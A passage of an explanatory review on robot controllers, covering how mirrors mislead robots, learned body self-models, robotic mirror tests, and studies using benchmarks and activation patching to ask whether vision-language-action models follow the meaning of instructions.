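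A mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated some of the tests with non-reflective panels of the same shape. For one controller, Awomo-0.5, they compared 120 matched pairs of runs, each pair having one run with two mirrors and one with two panels. The robot failed only with the mirrors in 42 pairs and only with the panels in 3. A physical arm controlled by π0.5 showed the same trend, succeeding in 77.5% of attempts without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored table.

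In some recordings the arm seems to reach for the reflection of an object. On three tasks with a mirrored table, a controller called VPP2 closed its gripper on nothing and lifted it in 95.6% of runs, compared with none on the ordinary table. The robot may have taken the reflection for a real object, which would be a false representation much like the extra room on a laser map. Or the controller may have failed because the image was unlike anything in its training, without representing an object anywhere in particular. If the gripper kept closing exactly where the reflected object appeared to be, that would be good evidence of a false representation. Liu and colleagues describe some failures of this sort and others in which the arm misses the real object, and they say only that the behaviour is "consistent with" reaching for reflections.

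Controllers also differ in whether they correct for a misleading reflection after touching the mirror. Liu and colleagues placed a T-shaped block against a mirror, so that the block and its reflection formed a single shape, and had the robot push it clear. In one arrangement, VPP2 hit the mirror almost 12 times per run on average and moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled the arm by choosing among movement tools, also hit the mirror, but it kept changing its approach, corrected for the reflection and separated the block in all 15 runs.

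### Models of the robot's own body

Robots also need information about their own bodies. A factory arm's software stores the length of each segment and the position of each joint, and uses them to calculate where the gripper is. This model of the arm can be wrong. If the software's figure for the shoulder angle is off by one degree, the end of a one-metre arm will be about 17 mm from its calculated position, and the arm will miss small parts until a technician recalibrates it. A robot vacuum's planning software stores the vacuum's width and rules out gaps that are too narrow.

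Engineers normally supply these models. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out its own. It had eight motorised joints and could measure how far its body tilted. It began with a random movement, recorded the tilt, and generated 15 models of its body that might explain the result. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, tried it, and revised the models to fit the result. Bongard told Scientific American that this was "a rough analogue of natural selection", since models that predicted well multiplied and the others died out. After 16 rounds, the program used the best model to devise a way of walking, which the robot then carried out.

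When the researchers removed part of a leg, the tilt readings no longer matched the predictions. The robot repeated the process, arrived at a model with a shorter leg, and devised a different gait. The model was clearly a representation, because it determined the gait and was wrong about the body between the injury and the update. The researchers could inspect it directly because it was an explicit simulation rather than a neural network. In 30 trials of each method, the robot found the right arrangement of limbs more often when it chose movements by disagreement than when it chose them at random.

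The researchers gave the robot some information about its body in advance by limiting the candidate models to flat arrangements of eight limbs. After the damage, the robot could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model. Nothing in the model marked the body as the robot's own. If someone had connected the program to another robot's motors and sensors, it would have modelled that robot in the same way.

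Lipson's group later moved to Columbia University and replaced the explicit simulation with a neural network. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) recorded a robot arm's joint angles as it moved at random in front of five depth cameras. The network learned to estimate how far a point in space would be from the arm's surface at a given set of joint angles. An estimate of zero means that the arm would just touch the point. The estimates were accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or roughly 1 cm in a space one metre across. To touch a ball, the software searches for joint angles that bring the estimate for points on the ball close to zero. It avoids obstacles by rejecting positions in which the estimates for the obstacle's surface are too low, so the robot can rule out a collision without trying the movement first. Chen and colleagues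 also used the model to detect damage, such as a broken motor, and identify its type.

Later versions needed less equipment. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) used two-dimensional video instead of depth cameras. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) used video from a legged robot's own camera and detected damage by comparing predicted and actual motion. Its method also ran on the humanoid Atlas. But the 2023 model depended on clean outlines of the robot against a white background, as *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) points out. The method could handle cluttered scenes only after the 2025 paper added software to remove noise and separate the robot from its surroundings. Warehouses and kitchens rarely have such plain backgrounds, and an engineer's drawings of the robot are usually available, which probably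 explains why working robots seldom learn their body models from scratch.

### Robots that recognise themselves in a mirror

Psychologists have long tested self-recognition by secretly marking the face of an animal or small child, providing a mirror, and watching whether the subject touches the mark. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) lists chimpanzees, orangutans, bottlenose dolphins, Asian elephants and magpies among the species credited with passing. A robot can pass with quite simple machinery, although people often take a pass as proof of self-awareness.

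"Robot in the mirror" describes a mirror test of Nao, a small humanoid robot. A network learned to reproduce images of the robot's unmarked face. When the robot faced the mirror with a mark on its face, the network reproduced the marked area badly, so the software could find the mark by looking for the largest error. The software then made the robot reach for the mark, using a link the robot had already learned between places on its face and arm positions. The robot reached for its face because its designers had built in the connection between the image and the arm, whereas the test is interesting in animals because nobody builds this connection into them.

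A robot can also use movement to identify its reflection. *BrainCog* (2022) describes three identical robots that waved their arms in front of one mirror. Each had learned what its own arm movements look like, and picked the image that best matched its prediction. If a robot raises its arm by 30 degrees while the three reflected arms move by 30, 5 and −20 degrees, it will choose the reflection that moved by 30. It would make the same choice if that image belonged to another robot copying its movements, so it is detecting a match between commands and images. *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), which also used prediction errors, suggests that a robot can partly pass the mirror test without being self-conscious.

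Recent tests use general-purpose models that were not built for mirror tasks. In a simulation in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), a model steered a body whose colour it could see only in a mirror, and had to go to the cube of the same colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, choosing correctly in 90.5% of runs. Gemma 4 26B chose correctly in only 57.1%, although it had the mirror in view in every run. Sonnet's result is harder to interpret because in 61.9% of its runs it named its colour before the mirror had come into view. Ziliotto and colleagues treat success as a practical ability, not as evidence of self-awareness in the philosophical sense.

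A simulated version of the mark test was much harder. *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models move a hand to a mark on the body that they could see only by reflection. People succeeded every time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 17% of the time, and choosing moves at random worked 1.5% of the time. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Unlike choosing a cube, the task also requires the model to work out from a reflection which way to move the hand, and it can fail at this even if it has correctly identified the body in the mirror.

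Some working robots have to tell their own bodies from everything else. An arm's depth camera will often capture the arm itself, and unless the software allows for this, it will treat the arm's elbow as an obstacle and keep the arm from moving. Engineers therefore have the software calculate from the joint angles where the arm should appear in the image and delete those points before it checks for obstacles. This method depends on an accurate stored model of the body. If a technician fits a longer tool and forgets to add it to the model, the software will count the tool as part of the surroundings, and the arm may stop to avoid hitting it.

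## Do robots follow the meaning of an instruction?

When someone tells a VLA-driven arm to put the sponge in the bowl and it does so, it may have followed the words, or it may only have recognised the table. If every training recording at that table showed the sponge going into the bowl, a network could match the recordings just as well from the camera image alone as from the image and the words. Repeating the same instruction at the same table can't show whether the arm's network uses the words.

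Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on information. Once a controller has the image, the most an instruction can add about the right movement is whatever uncertainty remained about the instruction itself:

information added by the instruction ≤ H(instruction | image)

Here H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If ten instructions are equally likely in one scene, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, H is log₂ 1, which is 0. In that case, a controller that follows the words and one that follows the scene make the same errors in training, so the recordings favour neither, though Lian and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that such recordings prevent a network from learning to depend on language. Other factors determine which controller the network learns, and they tend to favour the image.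 Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision Overrides Language* that a typical VLA receives a few dozen units of text but hundreds or thousands of units of image.

### Success without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instructions hidden and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

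They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. In three groups, each scene has only one task. The model without instructions succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of attempts in those groups, not far from the 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% of the model with instructions. In the fourth group, Goal, all ten tasks share a scene, so the robot might have to put a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The model without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of attempts in that group, compared with 97.4% for the model with them. A controller that picked one of the ten tasks regardless of the instruction would succeed about 10% of the time.

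Most of LIBERO is therefore a poor test of language. But the comparison model had never received instructions, so these results don't show that ordinary VLAs ignore theirs. Fang and colleagues took models trained with instructions and removed the instructions at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, from 96.9% to 51.7% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor π0. All three performed about equally well with instructions, but π0 relied on them far more than the others did.

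The scores on Goal are good evidence that VLAs can use an instruction to choose between tasks. But the training recordings included every one of those instructions in the same scene, so a controller could treat each sentence as a label for a routine. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that fits this explanation. A model could put the bowl on the stove and turn on the stove, but consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

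### Nonsense words and missing objects

Zhou and colleagues object that LIBERO's tests differ from its training tasks only by small shifts in the objects' starting positions. They made bigger changes and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In one example, the instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. When the researchers replaced this instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm still reached for the salad dressing along almost the same path. When they swapped the bottle for alphabet soup and kept the original instruction, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper grasped at empty air.

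Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recall memorised movements. Grasping at nothing suggests a habit tied to a place, but it is at least as much a failure of vision as of language. The conclusion is also too broad for π0.5, which often succeeded with moved targets in the LIBERO-MAX tests described earlier. Even in LIBERO-PRO, it sometimes succeeded until an object had moved about 0.4 simulator units, whereas the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2.

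The results from the nonsense instructions are hard to interpret. "Xxx" has no meaning, so no response to it is correct, and the training recordings presumably never showed an arm staying still because the words made no sense. A robot that understands instructions may well do its usual task when it can't make one out. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning is no better as a test, because a controller that ignores the words will pass it. A counterfactual instruction test avoids both problems because the experimenter keeps the scene fixed and asks for something else that the robot could do there.

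### Requests for a different object

Fang and colleagues built such a test, LIBERO-CF, by writing 50 new tasks for LIBERO's existing scenes. Fifteen involve objects that had only been part of the background in training, ten name a different object, ten are longer jobs with new targets, and fifteen involve objects that never appeared in fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks). In each run, the researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot finished the requested job. They recorded the same two things for the job that the scene had always gone with in training. These are the averages over the four groups, in per cent:

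| Controller | Touched requested object | Finished requested job | Touched training object | Finished training job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

The robots had not practised the new jobs in these scenes, so some of the failures to finish were probably due to clumsiness. To find out how much the familiar object mattered, Fang and colleagues removed it from the scenes in the background-object group and gave the same instructions. On average, the share of runs in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the share of finished jobs rose from 20% to 40%. The controllers hadn't become more skilful, so the familiar object must have been drawing them away from the requested one, though they still failed to finish 60% of the jobs without it there.

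Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect of the words. Their method computes one movement from the image alone and another from the image and the instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

final movement = image-only movement + ω × (movement with instruction − image-only movement)

Suppose the image alone would send the gripper 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 6 cm, a shift of 4 cm to the right. If ω is 3, the formula triples the shift to 12 cm, and the gripper goes 2 cm to the right. When π0.5 supplied both movements, the formula raised the share of runs in which the robot touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and the share of jobs it finished from 13.2% to 16.8%. The formula can only magnify a difference that the instruction already makes, so the instruction must often have been shifting the movement in the correct direction, but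 too weakly.

Jiang and colleagues, whose probes came up in the previous section, ran a tighter version of the test and extended it to physical robots. Each of their ten simulated scenes, from LIBERO's Object group, contains six groceries. The instruction always has the same form, and only the name of the grocery changes, so that "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" might become "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". Every alternative was visible and within reach, and the training set included all of them. The researchers tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. They also tested the two VLAs on physical robots in six scenes. The old target is the object that the original instruction named, and the figures are percentages of trials:

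| Controller | Went for new target | Succeeded with new target | Went for old target | Succeeded with old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulated | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, physical | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, physical | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

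All four controllers went for the requested item less often than an arm choosing at random among the six simulated groceries, which would do so in about 17% of trials. Clumsiness can't explain this, because the arms usually handled the old target without trouble. Learning to predict future images didn't help, since the two world-action models kept going for the old target about as often as GR00T did.

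The two teams got similar results for π0.5. It touched the requested object in 11.4% of runs in the LIBERO-CF group that names a different object, and it went for the new target in 13.0% of trials here. If understanding a word means using it to act correctly when circumstances change, these arms did not understand "milk" in a scene where they had learned to fetch the ketchup.

### What the words do change

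A controller that fetches the wrong grocery may still be sensitive to language. Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with sentences made from random words, which could produce something like "Please inspect the rusty trophy carefully". They then counted how often the robot did the original task anyway. The table compares LIBERO's Object group, where the scene is enough to identify the task, with its Goal group, where it isn't. The figures are success rates in per cent:

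| Controller | Object, original instruction | Object, random sentence | Goal, original instruction | Goal, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 98.0 | 11.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 52.8 | 97.5 | 4.0 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 4.8 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 49.2 | 97.2 | 12.0 |

On the Goal tasks, success fell to roughly the rate expected from a random choice among ten, or below it, so these controllers depend on the instruction when nothing else identifies the task. Success on the Object tasks also fell, by half for LingBot-VA, whereas a controller that ignored language completely would have performed as before. A sentence unlike any in training may just disturb the network's calculations, so the drop doesn't show that the network recognized the sentence as irrelevant.

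Random nouns lowered success rates less than random sentences did. On Goal, π0.5 still succeeded in 81.5% of attempts, and FastWAM in 49.0%, after the researchers replaced the object names in the instructions. The remaining words may have been enough to identify the task. For example, the researchers' list of replaceable nouns includes "bowl" but not "stove", so an instruction to put the bowl on the stove would still have mentioned the stove.

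To see how the planned movement formed inside each network, Jiang and colleagues also took one successful run per model, read out a provisional movement at every layer, and measured how much it changed with the instruction. Random sentences generally changed it most, followed by the name of another visible object, then the name of an absent object. However, this measures only the size of the change, and a movement can change a lot without heading any closer to the milk.

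The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. This is less surprising than it sounds, because they read the network's internal states at the positions of the instruction's words, and one of those words was "milk". The result shows that the network retains the word, but not that it has connected the word to the carton on the table, a connection that philosophers and roboticists call grounding.

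In one example, π0.5 seems to have failed to connect the name of the requested object to the right part of the image. The researchers changed its instruction from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce and examined its attention, the weights that determine how much one part of the input contributes to the processing of another. When processing the words for the requested object, the model still gave most weight to the part of the image that showed the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce with both instructions.

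Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much the instruction as a whole contributed to the movement. For π0.5, its share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO and 9.7% on the physical robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO and 13.5% on the physical robot. They describe these contributions as weak, but a small share can still matter a great deal, since one word is enough to distinguish milk from ketchup. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated set of 50 two-armed tasks, the instruction's share for π0.5 was only about 1.7%, yet random sentences lowered its success from 72.8% to 48.9%.

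### Instructions that go against a habit

The controllers in these tests had mostly learned one task per scene. Ai and colleagues report better results for π0.7, which Physical Intelligence trained on much more varied data and tested without further training for particular tasks. They deliberately chose tasks that contradicted habits in the training recordings.

In the recordings of clearing a table, trash went into a trash bin and dishes went into a bin for dirty dishes. The researchers told the robot to do the opposite with twelve objects: seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of trash, such as plastic bottles and chip bags. It earned one point for each object it put in the requested bin. A robot that sorted as in the recordings would score 0, and one that sorted at random would score about 6. π0.7 scored far higher than π0.5 and π0.6. This is strong evidence that the words directed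 its movements, because neither the scene nor the usual routine would lead a robot to throw plates in the trash.

A second test reversed another routine. The recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, and the company had collected none that showed the reverse. The robot had to take a plate of frozen food out of the microwave and put it in the fridge. This test is weaker because the researchers gave four of the six points for opening and closing the two doors, so a robot could score well without moving the food.

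π0.7 needed the subgoal images described earlier to do well on the microwave task. The separate network that produces them began as an image generator trained on material from the web. Much of the interpretation of the instruction may therefore have happened in that network, before the VLA produced any movement. If the robot understood the instruction, that understanding came from the two networks together.

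Ai and colleagues also tested indirect requests. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all managed direct requests such as "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did much better than the other two on indirect ones such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and better still with the generated images. Indirect requests are a harder test of meaning because the robot has to connect soup with a spoon without being given the word "spoon". In another experiment, people gave the robot sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. π0.7 again followed more instructions than its predecessors.

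Physical Intelligence developed the model, chose the test tasks, scored the runs and compared the results only with those of its own earlier models. Ai and colleagues also concede that they can't say for certain which tasks are new to the robot, because the training data is so large that related skills may appear in it under another label. They report success rates of 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks, and often above 90% on familiar ones.

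### How much narrow fine-tuning explains

Researchers usually fine-tune a VLA on recordings of the tasks they plan to use before they test it. Fang and colleagues blame much of the failure on this step, because the recordings cover only a few of the tasks possible in each scene.

Jiang and colleagues found changes inside π0.5 that fit this explanation. They gave it all 60 combinations of ten scenes and six requested objects, and compared its internal states before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the states for the same requested object were similar across scenes. Afterward, the states in the middle layers were similar for the same scene, whatever the requested object. The contrast between LIBERO's groups also fits this explanation, because the controllers learned to use the instruction to tell tasks apart where several tasks shared a scene in training.

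Still, Jiang and colleagues did not run the target-swap test on the models before fine-tuning, and they say that the internal changes don't establish a cause. Broad training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 and π0.6 on many kinds of task, but both struggled to reverse the table-clearing habit. A large dataset can contain thousands of scenes and still show only one routine in each. π0.7 differs from its predecessors in its data, prompts and use of generated images, so it is unclear which change contributed most to its success.

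A more direct experiment would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same scenes, with the same number of recordings. One copy would learn a single task per scene and the other several. Researchers would then ask both to fetch an object that neither had fetched in that scene. If narrow data is the main cause, the copy trained on several tasks per scene should do much better.

### Which working robots this affects

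All of this evidence comes from research models, and most of it from simulation. The physical robots in the target-swap test ran models that researchers had fine-tuned for the experiment, while π0.7 ran on physical robots without such fine-tuning. A manufacturer that trains on more varied recordings may get better results, as Physical Intelligence reports for π0.7. It may also fine-tune just as narrowly for a customer's site.

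This problem doesn't arise for most robots now in use. A welding arm isn't given instructions in words. When an owner selects "kitchen" in a robot vacuum's app, the program looks up the room with that label on its map, so no trained habit can send the vacuum to the bedroom instead.

A VLA that does one job at one factory station could ignore its instruction for months without anyone noticing, because the fault would show only when a supervisor asked for a different part from the same tray. Homes are riskier because people often want an exception to a routine when the room looks the same as usual. If the training recordings always showed mugs going from the table into the dishwasher, a robot may put every mug in the dishwasher even when its owner has asked it to leave the blue one. Buyers can check for this without access to the software by leaving the table exactly as it is and asking for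 something else.

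## Changing a controller's internal states to see what they do

If a home robot is asked to leave the blue mug on the table but puts it in the dishwasher, its owner doesn't know why the instruction failed. A linear probe can't settle the question, because the network may retain the word "blue" but rarely act on it, as Jiang and colleagues' controllers did with the names of groceries. Researchers therefore change the internal states and see whether the robot's movement changes.

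The owner of a robot vacuum changes one of its internal states by drawing a no-go line on its map. A VLA has no such map, so researchers have to work with long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody assigned.

### Activation patching

The standard method is activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a network into another. Suppose a table has one plate on the left and one on the right. The researchers give the controller a camera image and the instruction "put the mug on the left plate", and save the numbers that each layer produces. They then run it on the same image with "right plate" instead. Finally, they repeat this second run but replace the numbers at one layer with those saved from the first, and let the later layers continue from there. The effect of the layer is

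effect = M(second run with the layer's states replaced) − M(second run unchanged)

M is a score for the network's output, such as the distance between the place the network aims for and the left plate. If M is 20 cm in the unchanged second run and 5 cm after the replacement, the effect is −15 cm, and the copied states must carry much of the difference between "left" and "right". If M stays at 20 cm after the replacement, the effect is zero, even if a probe can easily read "left" from those states.

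Unlike a probe, which only finds correlations, patching shows how a state affects the robot's behavior. But a large effect may not be evidence of understanding. Copying the signals in the cable to an arm's motors would also change the arm's movement completely, even though the cable only carries them. So researchers need to consider where in the network they intervened when they interpret an effect.

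### Neurons associated with "slow"

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, set internal values by hand instead of copying them from another run. One part of each layer in a VLA computes a weighted sum:

output = a₁ × v₁ + a₂ × v₂ + a₃ × v₃ + …

Each v is a list of numbers fixed by training, and each a is the current activity of one artificial neuron. VLAs are built from models that predict text, so researchers can list the words that each v makes more likely. For one neuron, the top words included "slow", "slowest" and "calm". Häon and colleagues chose groups of neurons whose words shared a theme and held their activity at a constant value, whatever the camera showed.

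They first tried this on OpenVLA in ten simulated tasks. With "fast" neurons held active, the gripper moved 27.73% further on average than with "slow" neurons. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large, depending on how many neurons they activated and how strongly. They also activated "up" neurons, but they reported movement along the y axis, which may not be vertical in that simulator.

Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on 75 recordings of a physical UR5 arm putting a toy penguin in a basket. In each recording, the arm lifted the penguin to a low, medium or high point on the way. The instruction was always "place penguin in basket", so nothing in the new recordings linked the word "low" to the low movements. When they set the activations of six "low" neurons to 10, the arm carried the penguin lower than in any other condition. Activating six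 randomly chosen neurons made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating the "low" neurons.

Changing the "high" neurons, however, had little effect on the arm's movement. Similarly, changing the "slow" neurons affected its speed, but changing the "fast" neurons had almost no effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. That is possible, but it leaves only the "low" and "slow" results as evidence.

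Their speed test was also indirect. At every step the software computed what the arm would do under each condition, but the arm carried out only the movement computed without intervention. The "slow" neurons therefore shortened the predicted steps but never slowed the robot itself. Three of the six neurons in that group were associated mainly with "safe", because the researchers had searched for both words. Still, the results are hard to explain unless this network had some connection between words from its original text training and the size or height of a movement, which is a modest form of grounding for "low" and "slow".

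### Copying one task's states into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang ran a much larger study, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (March 2026, later revised). It covers over 420,000 trial runs, almost all simulated, of five VLAs and ACT, a small controller that takes no instructions. In their main experiment, they recorded a controller's states at each step of task A. Then they put it in the scene for task B and overwrote its states with those from A, step by step.

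π0.5 has two parts: a vision-language model that processes the images and the words, and a smaller network, the action expert, that turns the result into movements. In the main test Grant and colleagues overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert. The robot finished task B in only 2.6% of 1,968 runs. In 99.6% of them its movement was closer to A's than to B's.

Grant and colleagues measured how close two movements were by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A run counted as following A if its cosine with A's movement exceeded its cosine with B's by more than 0.05, and they left out runs where the two cosines were within 0.05 of each other. A run can therefore count as following A without reproducing A's movement. In a smaller test of 35 runs, which all counted as following A, the average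 cosine was 0.55 with A and 0.15 with B.

The results for the other VLAs depend a lot on the measure. The last column of the table includes the near-ties, and for X-VLA and GR00T it also uses the gripper's velocity and fewer runs. The figures other than the number of runs are percentages:

| Controller | Runs | Finished task B | Closer to A, main measure | Closer to A, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
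| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 6.7 |

SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two quite different results, 78.6% for copying into its action expert and 25.6% for copying into its vision-language model. Its design also let the software overwrite only part of each layer's state, so its results aren't directly comparable with π0.5's. GR00T's figure falls from 57.0% to 6.7% on the second measure, which makes it doubtful that the copied states steered GR00T towards A at all. The claim that copied states reproduce A's movement is well supported for π0.5 but much less so for VLAs in general.

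Overwriting a network's states could also just disrupt it. To check, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's states with random numbers of the same overall size. The movement was then closer to A's in 45.5% of 200 runs, about chance level, so the effect of the copied states must come from their content.

In another set of π0.5 runs, copying A's states in order made every run follow A, and copying them in shuffled order still did so in 87.0% of runs. A shuffled recording can't guide an arm through a task from beginning to end, so the measure must also reflect something less specific, such as a general tendency to move towards one side of the table.

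### A physical arm and a moved object

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical UR10e arm with a version of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on seven tabletop tasks. They used two of these tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they asked for the toy task but copied in states from the stacking task, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they asked for stacking but copied in states from the toy task, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 runs, and in the rest it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without copied states, the arm never did the task it hadn't been asked to do.

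Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order. The researchers infer that fine-tuned VLAs store movements tied to positions in the workspace rather than an abstract representation of the task.

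The inference is weaker than the perfect score makes it seem, because overwriting layers 16 and 17 may simply copy the motor commands. The action expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so these are the last two, and very little processing happens between them and the commands.

An appendix to the paper largely confirms this. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers, called noise, and refining them in several steps. When the last layers contain A's states, every refinement is the one computed for A, and the result is

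final command = A's command + (noise in this run − noise in A's run)

Suppose A's command for one joint was 0.30, generated from starting noise of 0.10. If the new run starts from noise of 0.25, its final command is 0.30 + (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.45. If it also starts from 0.10, the noise terms cancel and the command is 0.30. Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that reusing the noise reproduces A's action exactly. In the physical experiments they reused it at every step, because the error added by different noise made the arm follow A only weakly.

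The arm in the moved-object test was therefore receiving almost a replay of its earlier commands. A welding arm on a fixed program would also have gone to the old position 50 times out of 50. The result would have been the same even if the network had used an excellent concept of a block to compute those commands, because the copying happened after the stage where it would have used that concept.

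Grant and colleagues also report that when no states were copied and the controller was given the instruction for the moved object, the arm reached for the object in its new place. So in normal operation the controller used the camera image to work out where to go, at least for shifts of this size. The experiment does show that the last layers contain a movement already worked out for particular positions. Every controller has to reach that stage, including one that understands its task, because the joints need definite set points.

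Tests that change the scene and leave the network alone are better evidence about stored movements. In one LIBERO task, Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 failed in all of 25 consecutive starting arrangements, but succeeded in 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring ranges. This fits a movement learned for particular positions, but two other VLAs, X-VLA and SmolVLA, also failed in all of the same 25, so the cause might be something unusual about those arrangements. π0.5 also handled many but not all of the moved targets in LIBERO-MAX, so it probably depends only partly on familiar positions.

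### Putting a goal in without an instruction

A less prominent experiment in the same paper tells more about understanding, because it intervenes earlier. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, made of words such as articles and prepositions. They then edited the states of the vision-language model, but only where the instruction's words would have been. The scene was one in which π0.5 could do any of ten tasks. These are the results for π0.5, in successes at the chosen task:

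| Condition | Successes in 150 runs |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler | 12 |
| Filler, with the states replaced by averages from runs with the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler, with one fixed pattern added at every position | 113 |
| Filler, with a random pattern of the same size added | 6 |
| Filler, with the pattern for another task added | 2 |

The robot did almost as well with the states from the true instruction in place as if it had received the instruction itself. Adding one fixed pattern of numbers at layer 2 produced most of the effect. Unlike the copied states in the last layers, this pattern doesn't contain a finished movement, so the network still had to combine it with the camera image and compute the commands. Versions of the edit also worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but they had almost no effect on OpenVLA-OFT.

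The pattern therefore works as a goal in a weak sense, since adding it determines which task the robot does. But it may be only an internal label for a practised routine. Grant and colleagues computed each pattern from runs of the same task in the same scene, so the robot only did things it had already learned to do there. They also didn't test whether the pattern could override a competing instruction, which would be a good measure of its strength.

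Experiments on SmolVLA give some further support for a division between choosing a task and moving. Copying internal states from another task into its action expert tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while copying them into its vision-language model tended to make the arm stall.

### What the revision changed

Grant and colleagues changed one important result between versions of their paper. In March they reported that π0.5 succeeded almost as often with an empty instruction (80.0%) as with the real one (83.3%) on LIBERO's Goal tasks, and concluded that it did not respond to changes in its prompt. In the revised version, with 500 runs per condition, an empty instruction reduces success from 92.6% to 5.8% on those tasks and from 91.0% to 31.6% on the Object tasks. The new figures agree much better with other researchers' tests, in which VLAs depended on the instruction when the scene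 allowed several tasks.

The March version also claimed that vision dominates, partly because π0.5, when run without an instruction, recovered most of its performance once the researchers copied in states from a normal run. But those states came from the vision-language model, which had processed the true instruction along with the image, so the copying may have reintroduced the instruction.

A controller can depend on the words of an instruction without following their meaning. In 30 runs of the revised study, Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, and it did the task in 96.7% of them.

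### Five ways of altering an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used patching to find out which kinds of change in an instruction matter, and at which layers. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of Nvidia's model, and altered the instructions for ten long LIBERO tasks in five ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "mug" becomes "cup" |
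| More general word | "mug" becomes "drinking vessel" |
| Reversed direction | "left" becomes "right" |
| Absent object | "mug" becomes "trombone" |
| Empty instruction | No words at all |

Wulff and Cangelosi used 10,000 moments from existing recordings, and no robot moved during the study, even in simulation. They fed the controllers the recorded images with altered instructions, and copied internal states from the run with the original instruction into the part of each network that generates movement. Their score M measures how far the network's output is from the output that would have produced the recorded movement.

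Patching every layer separately takes a lot of computing, so they mostly used a shortcut called attribution patching:

estimated effect = (original state − altered state) × slope of M

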